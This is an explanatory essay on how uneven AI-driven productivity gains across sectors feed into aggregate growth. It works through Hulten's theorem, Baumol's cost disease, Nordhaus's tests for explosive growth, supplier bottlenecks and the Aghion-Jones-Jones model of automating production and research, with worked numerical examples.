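# How uneven AI progress across research fields changes growth in multi-sector models

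## How growth in separate sectors adds up

A multi-sector growth model splits an economy into industries, gives each industry its own rate of technical progress, and uses these rates to calculate how fast the whole economy grows. Economists have long used such models to study how workers move from farms to factories and then to services. Since the late 2010s they have also applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI may speed progress in some fields far more than in others. For example, an AI system can write, run and correct a program within minutes, but a clinical trial takes years however quickly someone designs the drug, and a power station needs steel, permits and a building crew.

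If software improves several times faster than before while nursing, farming and construction improve at about the same pace as before, GDP growth might rise with software or stay close to growth in the slow sectors. Published models disagree widely. In one, the gain is about 2% of GDP, while in another, growth explodes within six years. The models nevertheless start from the same few pieces of growth theory.

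### Productivity and the weighted sum

A bakery can sell more bread by hiring bakers and buying ovens. If it makes more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs, has risen. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the growth of each input weighted by its share of costs, and count the remainder as TFP growth. If output grows 3%, labour (60% of costs) grows 1% and capital (40%) grows 2%, the inputs account for 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 percentage points, leaving TFP growth of 1.6%. The remainder includes measurement errors as well as better technology, but it is the usual measure of technical progress.

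Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved how the sector figures combine. In an economy with competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output),

aggregate TFP growth = sum over all sectors of (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × (sector's TFP growth).

The economist Evsey Domar proposed these weights in 1961. Hulten showed that the weighted sum equals the rate at which an economy's possible output grows when its labour and capital stay fixed, a result economists now call Hulten's theorem.

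The weights can add up to more than one, because some sectors sell to other sectors. Suppose households buy bread worth 100, and bakers pay millers 40 for the flour in it. GDP is 100, since it counts only final purchases, but total sales are 140, so the weights add up to 1.4. A 1% productivity gain in both trades raises GDP by about 1.4%, because bakers make more bread from the same inputs and also get more flour from the same mills. Where every sector sells only to final buyers, each weight is the sector's share of total expenditure, and the weights add up to one.

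TFP growth also understates what technical progress does for GDP, because higher productivity leads to more investment, which raises output further. In an earlier calculation for the United States in 1948–66, Hulten attributed 34% of output growth to productivity on the usual measure, and nearly 64% when he included the capital that productivity growth had made possible. Forecasts of TFP and GDP growth from the same model can therefore differ a good deal.

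Hulten's theorem describes rates of change at one moment, using the weights of that moment. Those weights shift as productivity rises, which hardly matters for small changes but can matter a lot for large ones. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief therefore write the economy's gain from AI as the sum of sector gains at today's weights, plus a correction they call the Baumol effect. This effect is the fall in aggregate growth when spending and workers shift towards sectors whose productivity grows slowly.

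### Why the weights move

The name comes from the economist William Baumol. His paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows at a steady rate g, and a stagnant sector, where it does not grow. His extreme example of stagnation was a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes five players half an hour each, and audiences would object to using fewer players or playing faster. In his model, labour is the only cost and both sectors pay the same wage. If that wage rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, the cost of making a progressive-sector good, such as an air conditioner, stays constant, while the cost of a concert rises at rate g without limit.

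What follows depends on the buyers. If they keep the split of their spending fixed, concerts become steadily scarcer relative to air conditioners. Baumol saw this happening to the theatre, to hand-made furniture and to large stately houses. But buyers may insist on having both outputs in the old proportions, and in higher education he thought families were paying whatever it took. Labour then has to move into the stagnant sector. With K for the initial ratio of stagnant-sector to progressive-sector workers, and t for years elapsed, total output grows at

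g ÷ (1 + K·e^(gt)),

which falls towards zero. Take g = 2% and a workforce that starts out evenly split. Growth begins at 1%, drops to 0.66% after 35 years and to 0.24% after a century, by which time 88% of workers are in the stagnant sector. The fraction 1 ÷ (1 + K·e^(gt)) is simply the progressive sector's share of employment and, with labour as the only cost, of spending. So Baumol's formula is the weighted sum again, in a case where one sector contributes nothing and the other's weight keeps shrinking.

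His central premise was that an activity's technological structure determines which group it belongs to. He qualified this by writing that the difference was one of degree, and that mass media had already produced close substitutes for live performance with spectacular gains in productivity. He thought that only a complete revolution in teaching methods could lift the limits on class size. His model cannot show whether AI tutoring is such a revolution, because its growth rates are assumptions.

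In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2004) replaced Baumol's two cases with a rule for any number of sectors. Buyers in their model choose among goods according to a CES function, which combines the goods with one constant elasticity of substitution, ε. This elasticity measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. Sectors differ only in TFP growth, and workers and capital move freely between them.

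The rule takes little algebra. Competition makes relative prices mirror relative productivity: if TFP rises 1% more in software than in haircuts, software becomes 1% cheaper relative to haircuts. Buyers then raise the relative quantity of software by ε%. Spending is price times quantity, so relative spending on software changes by (ε − 1)%. Over any stretch of time,

share of sector 1 ÷ share of sector 2 = constant × (TFP of sector 1 ÷ TFP of sector 2)^(ε − 1).

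When ε is below one, the goods are complements. People buy somewhat more of the good that has become cheaper, but not enough to offset its lower price, so the fast sector's share of spending falls. When ε is above one, they buy enough more to raise that share. When ε equals one, the two effects cancel and spending shares stay constant, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Baumol's fixed proportions correspond to ε = 0.

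For broad sectors such as manufacturing and services, the evidence favours a low elasticity, ε. Researchers comparing countries and periods have found that services' share of spending varies a great deal, while their share of the quantities people consume varies little. Ngai and Pissarides point out that a small ε produces this pattern. They also acknowledge that people may spend a larger fraction of their income on services as they grow richer, which would shift spending shares even if productivity grew equally in every sector. Both explanations can hold at once, and the more of the shift that rising income explains, the weaker a falling share is as evidence about ε.

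The elasticity of substitution also varies with the goods being compared. It is surely low between food and medical care. It may well exceed one between typewriters and electronic word processors, an example Ngai and Pissarides give, and in that case workers move towards the product that improves faster. Software is hard to describe with a single elasticity because some of it replaces other goods and services outright, while some is useful only alongside machines, buildings and people.

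### A sector with 5% of spending

A two-sector example shows how much the elasticity matters, and how soon. Software has 5% of spending and its productivity grows 10% a year. Everything else has 95% and grows 1%. Both sell only to final buyers, and growth compounds continuously. At the start,

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%.

After 20 years, the nine-point gap in growth rates has multiplied software's relative productivity by e^(0.09 × 20) = 6.05, and its relative price has fallen to about a sixth. With an elasticity ε of 0.5, the ratio of software spending to other spending has fallen from 5 ÷ 95 = 0.0526 to 0.0526 × 6.05^(−0.5) = 0.0214, so software is now 2.1% of all spending. Aggregate growth is 0.021 × 10% + 0.979 × 1%, or about 1.19%. The same steps with other elasticities give the rest of the table.

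| Elasticity | Software's share after 20 years | Aggregate growth after 20 years | Total rise in output over the 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 1.19% | 30% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 2.03% | 41% |

After 20 years, the three economies still have fairly similar output, but their growth rates differ more and continue to diverge. After 50 years, growth is about 1.05% with an elasticity of 0.5, close to its floor of 1%, and about 4% with an elasticity of 1.5, rising toward 10%.

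If AI raises software's growth from 10% to 19% a year and the elasticity stays at 0.5, aggregate growth starts higher, at 1.9%. But software's share shrinks so fast that after 20 years it is below 0.9%, and aggregate growth has fallen to 1.16%, slightly less than in the economy with slower software growth. Output still grows more over the 20 years, by 33% instead of 30%, because the faster software growth raises aggregate growth in the early years, before software's share has shrunk much.

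Ngai and Pissarides explain this by showing that average TFP growth, weighted by spending, changes each year by −(1 − ε) times the variance of growth rates across sectors, with the same weights. The drag therefore depends on the square of the gaps between sectors' growth rates. In the example, it starts at about 0.02 percentage points a year when software grows at 10%, and at about 0.08 when software grows at 19%, which doubles the gap.

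Ngai and Pissarides find that the economy's growth rate can stay constant while workers keep moving between sectors, whereas Baumol concluded that it would fall to zero. They attribute the difference to capital, which Baumol left out for simplicity. In their model, one sector, manufacturing, makes all the machines. As long as its TFP grows steadily, so does the stock of machines, which every sector uses. The result requires a particular assumption about how people trade off present against future consumption, though growth is nearly constant without it.

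The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ngai and Pissarides measure total output in units of manufactured goods. Measured by what people consume, growth in their model equals the weighted average of TFP growth across sectors, which falls as Baumol expected, plus a constant contribution from capital. Suppose capital earns a third of income and manufacturing TFP grows 2% a year. Capital then contributes one percentage point. If TFP in the slowest sector grows 0.5% a year, consumption growth slows towards 1.5%, which is still far from stagnation. The example also suggests that rapid progress in one sector helps the slow sectors if it improves equipment that firms install, but not if it improves a consumer good.

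### Where a sector's growth comes from

In the example the 10% and the 1% were simply given. To say how AI might change them, economists use an ideas production function, an equation that gives new technology as a function of research effort and existing technology. A common form, for a sector with technology level A and research effort S, is

growth rate of A = c × S × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year for ever. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace. Steady growth of A then equals the growth of S divided by β.

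The same equation gives the returns to research, r, a measure used throughout the literature on AI and growth. r is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Here r equals 1 ÷ β, so it is lower where ideas get harder to find more quickly.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether β is zero. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, then compared it with the progress that followed. For the United States as a whole, this number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell somewhat, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. National totals can mislead because research may have spread over more products, so they also studied single products, diseases and firms, and found declines in progress per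 researcher almost everywhere. For example, doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Computer chips have some of the best returns to research, even though output per researcher fell by 6.8% a year. Chip density grew by about 35% a year over the same period, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, output per researcher fell about 5% a year while TFP grew only 1.5% a year, which puts β above 3. Most of the figures for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7. Chip research became so much less productive because the industry added so many researchers, and their work raised chip density a great deal. A β of 0.2 means an r of 5, so doubling research effort would eventually raise chip density to 32 times what it would otherwise have been. With a β of 3, the same doubling would eventually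 raise technology by about 26%.

These numbers should be treated with some caution because chip density and crop yield are not TFP, and β depends on how progress is measured. Estimates for a single crop can also vary widely. For cotton, one calculation shows research productivity falling and another shows it rising. In some branches of cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade before it fell. Bloom and colleagues also note that established firms may have turned to research that protects their market position, which would lower output per researcher even if ideas were no harder to find. The basic pattern is less contested. Clancy's review of the evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite the intense debate. Much of the argument is about defining an idea as a constant percentage improvement, and Bloom and colleagues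 concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

### Production and research

AI can raise a sector's productivity by doing some of its work or by speeding up the research that improves it. Aghion, Jones and Jones model these two effects separately in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and the equations above show why the distinction matters.

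AI that helps with production raises A directly. If AI tools make software firms 10% more productive, and software accounts for 5% of spending, total output rises by about 0.5%. That gain lasts, but growth then returns to its earlier rate unless the tools keep improving.

When AI helps with research, it raises S, research effort. If AI doubles research effort in software, the sector's growth immediately doubles from 10% to 20% in the example, and aggregate growth rises from 1.45% to 1.95%. Growth then slows as the easier ideas run out. Assuming that effort otherwise keeps growing at the rate that sustained the original 10%, software still grows at about 18% a year after five years if β is 0.2, but at only about 11% if β is 3. A single jump in research effort, however large, moves technology to a higher path without permanently raising its growth rate. Growth stays higher only if effort keeps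 growing faster than before.

AI might bring that about, because the results of research on chips and software are inputs to AI research. Whether this feedback loop fades or leads to explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, depends largely on r in the sectors involved. It also depends on which research tasks the loop cannot speed up. If those tasks are essential, they limit the pace of research as a whole, much as slow sectors limit the growth of the economy when ε is below one.

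Aggregate growth depends just as much on the sector in which AI speeds up research. In the example economy, an extra percentage point of growth in the 95% outside software adds 0.95 points to aggregate growth at once. Software, the other 5%, would have to grow 19 points faster to add as much. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors is below one, software's contribution would then begin to shrink, while the weight on the slow sectors would keep rising.

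## Computers as a historical test

Since about 1970, computing has improved far faster than almost any other field. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, estimates that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors (the switches that carry out its calculations) as people could use in the 1970s. That is growth of about 45% a year over fifty years. During the same period, income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since the 1870s.

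The contrast is less stark than it looks, because information technology (IT) accounts for only about 4% of GDP. If everything in that 4% had improved as fast as transistor counts (37% a year, continuously compounded), the weighted sum from growth accounting would give 0.04 × 37% = 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, most of the growth that took place. But IT improved more slowly than that, because a computer with twice the transistors is rarely twice as useful, and firms also pay for software, screens and cables. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) estimated that computer prices fell about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods. At that rate, IT would contribute 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

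Steady growth is also consistent with computers having had a large effect. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from dropping below 2%. This fits the finding of Bloom and colleagues that each percentage point of progress takes more and more researchers. The growth rate alone therefore can't establish how much computers contributed. Spending is more informative because it bears directly on the elasticity of substitution.

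### What firms and households paid for computing

Jones charts "computer income", the share of US value added that goes to information technology, from 1985 to 2025. The share peaked near 4.5% around 2000 and then fell to about 3%, even though computers had spread into nearly every workplace and pocket. Jones argues that the quantity of computing rose enormously but its price fell even faster. He attributes this to weak links, since extra computing is worth little to a firm that lacks the people, materials or decisions to go with it.

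The rule from Ngai and Pissarides gives a rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and the rest of the economy. A fall in IT's share of income from 4.5% to 3% cuts the ratio of IT income to all other income by about a third. If relative prices fell 10% a year for 25 years, that cut implies an elasticity of about 0.83. If they fell only 5% a year, it implies about 0.66. Both values make computing a complement to the rest of the economy, though 0.83 is not far below one.

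The rise in computers' share before 2000 doesn't fit a constant elasticity below one. Computers were getting cheaper then too, so their share should have fallen throughout. Something else must have raised demand, and the obvious candidates are new uses, such as the personal computer and the internet. A new use can outweigh the effect of falling prices for a decade or more, so a few years of rising AI spending would not show that the elasticity is above one.

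By Nordhaus's figures, computers rose from about 2.0% of household consumption in 2000 to about 2.6% a decade later, which matches an elasticity of 1.25. Computers can therefore look like a substitute in household consumption data but a complement in data for the whole economy.

### Nordhaus on slow sectors and information goods

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions using US industry data for 1948–2001. Industries with slow technical progress clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. They also tended to take a growing share of spending, though this relationship was only marginally statistically significant. Nordhaus concluded that these shifts had lowered overall productivity growth, as Baumol predicted.

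In his second study, he asks whether information technology is pushing the economy towards explosive growth, which he calls the singularity and dates from the year when growth passes 20%. He released the study as a working paper in 2015 and published a revised version in 2021. The results below come from the 2015 version.

Consumers could set off explosive growth if they spent ever more of their income on the goods that improve fastest. To test this, Nordhaus compared changes in spending with changes in relative prices across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. The regression coefficient is roughly one minus the elasticity of demand, so a positive coefficient means that spending tends to rise where prices rise and demand is inelastic. For the whole period the coefficient was 0.44, which implies an elasticity of 0.56. Pooling the shorter periods gave 0.19, or an elasticity of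 0.81. For 1990–2013 alone it was −0.17, which would put the elasticity above one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

He also looked at six groups of information goods and services. Their combined share of spending rose in every period while their prices fell, but the individual groups followed no consistent pattern. The shares of internet services and information equipment rose, while those of video and photographic equipment fell. Internet services began with almost no spending, so their share had little room to fall.

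Shifting consumption took only 0.098 percentage points a year off consumption growth in a set of well-measured industries that make up about a third of GDP. Without petrol, the drag was 0.015 points. Most of this drag therefore came from drivers who keep buying fuel when its price jumps, and had little to do with computers.

Explosive growth could also begin in production. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", and the second keeps improving. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and growth in output per worker eventually falls to zero. If the elasticity is above one, that share approaches 100%. Information capital then produces almost all output, including more and better information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant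 workforce and information capital that improves 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years.

From this model he derived six signs to look for in US data.

| What should happen before explosive growth | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and drifted slightly down | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and close to 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
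| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012; information equipment rose from 1.8% to 4.5% by 1990, then fell to 3.7% | Positive |
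| Wages grow faster | Up 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Including the consumer test, five of the seven tests were negative. Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, the United States would reach that point around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near.

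The two positive results deserve more weight than a count of five to two suggests. Both use shares measured in current dollars, so errors in price indexes largely do not affect them, and Nordhaus thought they were perhaps the most useful of the six. But capital's share may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement problems, and says that economists do not understand the rise well.

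Mismeasurement might also hide productivity gains, particularly when apps are free. Nordhaus considers this and finds the effect negligible, but the arithmetic in the working paper is wrong. Consumers' purchases of IT are about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 points a year, the error for the whole economy would be 0.25 points, ten times the figure he gives. He values the free personal use of the internet at $135 billion a year, but his assumptions (245 million adults, half an hour a day, a net benefit of $9 an hour) imply about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 points of growth a year over two decades. Together, these corrections are too small to turn a flat trend into an explosive one, but they are larger than the drag he measured from shifting consumption and not trivial relative to TFP growth of 1.3%.

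In a 2023 draft of *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson give other reasons to doubt that unmeasured gains explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1970s. Statisticians surely also missed gains from new products in the decades after the Second World War. And outside the industries that make IT, the industries that used it most intensively had, if anything, slower output growth.

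### When an industry's suppliers advance at different speeds

In the models so far, slow sectors hold the economy back by absorbing more of its spending. In the published version of their paper (2024), Acemoglu and colleagues propose that slow sectors also hold back invention in other industries. A carmaker with better engine software and safety sensors can't build a much better car until batteries, drivetrains and tyres also improve. Batteries were the limiting component for years, until lithium-ion cells made fully electric cars practical. That one improvement also enabled the development of drones and electric aircraft.

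In their model, the chance of an innovation in an industry depends on the technology of all its suppliers, with diminishing returns to progress in any one of them. For a given average, uneven progress then produces fewer innovations than balanced progress. This leads to an equation they can estimate:

industry's TFP growth = b₁ × average TFP growth of its suppliers + b₂ × variance of its suppliers' TFP growth + other terms.

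The variance is the measure of imbalance. Each supplier is weighted by how much the industry spends on its products, and growth is measured over five-year periods. The data cover 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, plus 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987.

The baseline estimate of b₂ for manufacturing is −0.744, with a standard error of 0.121. Suppose an industry buys equally from two suppliers, and each supplier's TFP grows 20% over five years. If one supplier's TFP instead grows 10% and the other's 30%, average growth is unchanged but its variance rises from zero to 0.01, and the industry's own growth over those five years is about 0.7 percentage points lower.

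Imbalance increased. The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries tripled, from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006, and much of the rise came from computers and electronics. The estimates imply that if the variance across suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing TFP would have grown 6.5% in 1997–2007 instead of 3.3%. By these estimates, imbalance explains essentially all of the manufacturing slowdown and could explain most of the economy-wide slowdown. Acemoglu and colleagues call these magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive".

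The industries that pulled ahead included computers, storage devices and semiconductors. The main bottlenecks included pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators. Makers of surgical instruments and industrial valves were among the customers most held back. If this is right, a breakthrough in a lagging industry should speed up growth well beyond that industry.

A shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could create a false link between them. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues used productivity patterns in France, Germany and Britain to isolate technological changes that did not originate in the United States, and got almost the same coefficient. Future imbalance among suppliers did not predict an industry's current growth the way current imbalance did. They found a similar pattern in patents, where fields that draw on unevenly advancing fields patent less.

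Taken literally, the estimated equation implies that faster progress by a supplier can make its customers less productive, which never happens in the model. Faster growth by one supplier raises both the average growth across suppliers, which helps customers, and the variance, which hurts them. With the baseline coefficients (b₁ is 0.810), the harm outweighs the help once a supplier's growth exceeds the average by more than about 54 percentage points in five years. The equation is an approximation, and it is least reliable for extreme cases such as computers, which matter most here.

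The data are a bigger problem. Fernald and Piga (2023), in their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from other productivity data, and that the analysis does not address the speed-up of the mid-1990s or the slowdown a decade later. Correcting some oddities in the dataset made the result stronger, if anything. But when they repeated the analysis with better data, which divide the economy into fewer industries, uneven progress among suppliers appeared, if anything, to help growth. This reversal doesn't refute the idea, because broad industry groups may hide bottlenecks that a detailed dataset reveals, but it means that imbalance could account for anywhere from nearly all of the slowdown to none of it.

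### Tools and the tasks around them

Most of this evidence concerns machines that people operated. In Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so the person's part became the weak link. AI may do that part too. If so, an elasticity estimated between computers and human judgement would be a poor guide, because judgement would be getting cheaper along with computing.

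AI could raise growth much more than computers did. Suppose machines took over tasks that earn 30% of national income, and productivity in those tasks then rose 10% a year. This productivity growth would at first add 3 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 0.4 for IT in the earlier calculation. If the remaining tasks were complements, the 30% share would shrink over time, but it would start far above IT's share.

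Jones accepts much of this argument. In an earlier summary of his essay, he wrote that automating intelligence "arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors". He thinks growth may well accelerate, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti, in which every machine improves as computers did. The blogger's forecast is higher mainly because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

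Calculating machines replaced people outright, which blurs the counter-argument's distinction between tools and replacements. Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium because they could add several columns of figures at once. Machines eliminated the demand for that skill, but growth didn't change because adding figures was a small part of the economy's work. In a passage reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, Jones similarly says that earlier technologies automated some of the tasks involved in finding new ideas without changing the long-run growth rate.

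AI would differ from earlier computers, then, in how many tasks it takes over. Nordhaus thought that explosive growth would require machines to cover all human activities, including laying hands on patients and changing flat tyres. He meant his tests to be repeated. In the most direct one, if AI is taking over the complementary tasks, information technology's share of income should grow even as its prices fall. The share did rise as prices fell before 2000, but it shrank by about a third over the next quarter-century.

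## Aghion, Jones and Jones: growth limited by what is hard to improve

The share of income going to machines rises or falls depending on how many tasks they take over and how much cheaper they become at the tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues combined both in one model, released in 2017 and published as a book chapter in 2019. Economists still build on it. For example, a technical note by Latham-Proença (2026) on how countries behind the frontier might catch up after AI also describes production as a long list of necessary tasks that machines gradually become able to do.

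The starting point was a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which machines take over one task after another. Zeira's tasks combine with an elasticity of one, the Cobb-Douglas case, so capital's share of income equals f, the fraction of tasks that machines perform. In the long run, output per worker grows at

g ÷ (1 − f),

where g is TFP growth. The division by 1 − f captures the extra investment that productivity growth brings, which adds more to output when machines can do more of the work. If g is 1.33%, growth is 2% with a third of tasks automated and 2.7% with half. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues kept Zeira's account of automation and made the tasks complements.

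### More automated tasks, and cheaper ones

In their model, total output is a CES combination of many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution ε below one. One unit of capital produces one unit of an automated task, and one worker produces one unit of any other task. Firms spread their capital K evenly over the automated tasks, which make up a share f of the total, so each gets K ÷ f. They spread the workforce L evenly over the rest, so each gets L ÷ (1 − f).

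Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that firms double their capital without automating anything new. The output of every automated task doubles. In a CES function, a task's relative price is proportional to its relative quantity raised to the power −1/ε, which is −2 here, so the price of automated tasks relative to human ones falls to a quarter of its previous level. Because the quantity has doubled, spending on automated tasks halves relative to spending on human ones. That spending goes to the owners of machines, so capital's income halves relative to labour's.

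Automating more tasks pushes the other way. When machines take over a task, the income from it moves from workers to the owners of capital. Capital then has to cover more tasks, which makes each automated task scarcer and dearer, while workers crowd into fewer tasks and make those cheaper. Together, the two effects give

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/ε) × (K ÷ L)^(−(1 − ε)/ε).

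The first factor rises with automation and the second falls as capital accumulates, which Aghion and colleagues describe as a race. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no other technical progress, the ratio is (f ÷ (1 − f))² × (L ÷ K), and output is 1 ÷ (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L). The table applies these formulas to an economy with one unit of labour.

| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
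|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 33% |
| Ten times the capital | 50% | 20 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Ten times the capital and more automation | 76% | 20 | 11.5 | 33% |

With half the tasks automated, ten times as much capital raises output by only 43%. No amount of capital could raise output above a level of 4, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. If firms also automate half of those remaining tasks, the same tenfold increase in capital raises output more than fourfold, and capital's share of income does not change.

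Automation in this model raises output mainly by making labour less scarce. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are abundant, halving the number of tasks left to people has the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. Automation also dilutes capital, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect automation to act like an improvement in capital.

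### Three simulated paths

Nothing in the model determines how fast automation proceeds, so Aghion and colleagues assumed three different paths and simulated each.

| Automation | Other technical progress | Growth of GDP | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at zero; a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | None | Settles at 2% a year | Rises from zero to about a third |
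| Just fast enough to hold capital's share constant for 150 years, then stops | 2% a year | Rises ever faster for 150 years, then falls back towards 2% | Constant for 150 years, then falls |
| Alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without | 0.4% a year | Fluctuates | Fluctuates |

On the first path, machines end up doing almost all tasks, yet workers still earn about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive, while the automated ones are cheap. With an elasticity of 0.5, annual growth of 2% requires machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so they perform 63% of tasks after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. At this elasticity, capital's long-run share of income equals annual output divided by the capital stock, so it is a third if the capital stock is worth three years of output.

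This outcome requires capital to accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation. If it doesn't, labour stops being the scarce input and capital's share can approach 100%.

The second path shows that a constant capital share does not guarantee constant growth. Holding the share constant requires that

growth of output = TFP growth + f × growth of capital.

If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be 2% ÷ (1 − f), or 4% with half the tasks automated and 5% with 60%. Capital lags slightly while growth accelerates, so actual growth is somewhat lower, but it still rises with f. Aghion and colleagues call the required speed of automation a knife-edge condition. With an elasticity of 0.5, half the tasks automated and capital per worker growing 4% a year, f would have to grow exactly 1% a year, and the required rate would fall as automation advanced.

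Aghion, Jones and Jones chose the third path to resemble recent US experience, since it can produce a period with a high capital share and slow growth. In a signed evaluation of the paper, the economist Philip Trammell called this simulation rather ad hoc, because fluctuating automation will obviously produce fluctuating growth. He preferred the first path and thought its rising capital share was a strength. Capital's share has in fact risen. In this model, it can rise for centuries while machines and workers remain complements, though economists often take a rising share as a sign that they are substitutes. This weakens one of Nordhaus's two positive signs of approaching explosive growth, because the model combines a rising capital share with steady growth of 2%.

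The published chapter also compares robot use with capital shares across US industries. Aghion and colleagues report that motor-vehicle makers installed more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, followed by computers and electronics with less than 12%. But between 2004 and 2014, capital's share did not rise noticeably more in industries that added more robots. This pattern would appear if two opposing forces roughly cancelled, but it has many other possible explanations. Robots were still few, and market power and trade unions also affect how firms divide their income.

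### Machines that improve at their old tasks

On the first path, machines take over new tasks but never get better at the old ones. Aghion and colleagues thought this too extreme. They showed that growth can stay steady even if machines improve, as long as the improvement exactly offsets the dilution of capital as it is spread over more tasks. They left the question of why this might happen to later research.

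Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu developed this idea in 2024 with a model in which machines both take over new tasks and become more productive at the tasks they already perform. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the second kind of progress keeps the effective productivity of capital constant at all times, whereas in the original model it becomes constant only in the distant future.

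Let Z be a machine's productivity at a task it already performs, so that Z × K replaces K in the earlier formulas. Making machines ten times better then has the same effect as having ten times as many. In the example, if firms automate nothing new, this raises output by 43% and lowers capital's share to 5%. For growth to be steady with constant income shares, Z has to grow 1 ÷ (1 − ε) times as fast as f, the fraction of automated tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, if f rises 1% a year, from 50% to 50.5%, machines have to improve 2% a year. If they improve faster, capital's share falls even though automation continues.

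Computers may be an example, since they surely improved much faster than they took over new tasks. In this framework, that combination produces modest growth and a falling share of income for computing.

The balance between the two kinds of progress still looks like a coincidence, but Trammell and Korinek mention an incentive that could help maintain it. Capital accumulates as output grows, but labour does not, so inventors tend to earn more from technology that makes labour go further. When machines become very cheap relative to workers, automating another human task becomes more profitable.

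### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues next apply the same task structure to research. To isolate its effect, they let people alone produce goods, so that output is A × L, and divide research into tasks, a fraction f of which machines perform. The ideas production function becomes

growth rate of A = E × A^(−β),

where E is effective research effort, a CES combination of machines and researchers with an elasticity below one.

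If firms automate some research tasks once and then stop, capital keeps growing and the supply of human researchers comes to limit research. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the research tasks eventually quadruples effective effort. If β is 3, technology ends up about 59% higher than it would have been without the automation, and its growth returns to the old rate.

The result is different if machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year. Researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective effort keeps growing even if their number doesn't. In the long run, technology grows at

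(growth in the number of researchers + θ ÷ (1 − ε)) ÷ β.

If the elasticity is 0.5, β is 1 and the number of researchers grows 1% a year, technology grows 1% a year without automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, technology grows at a constant 3% a year.

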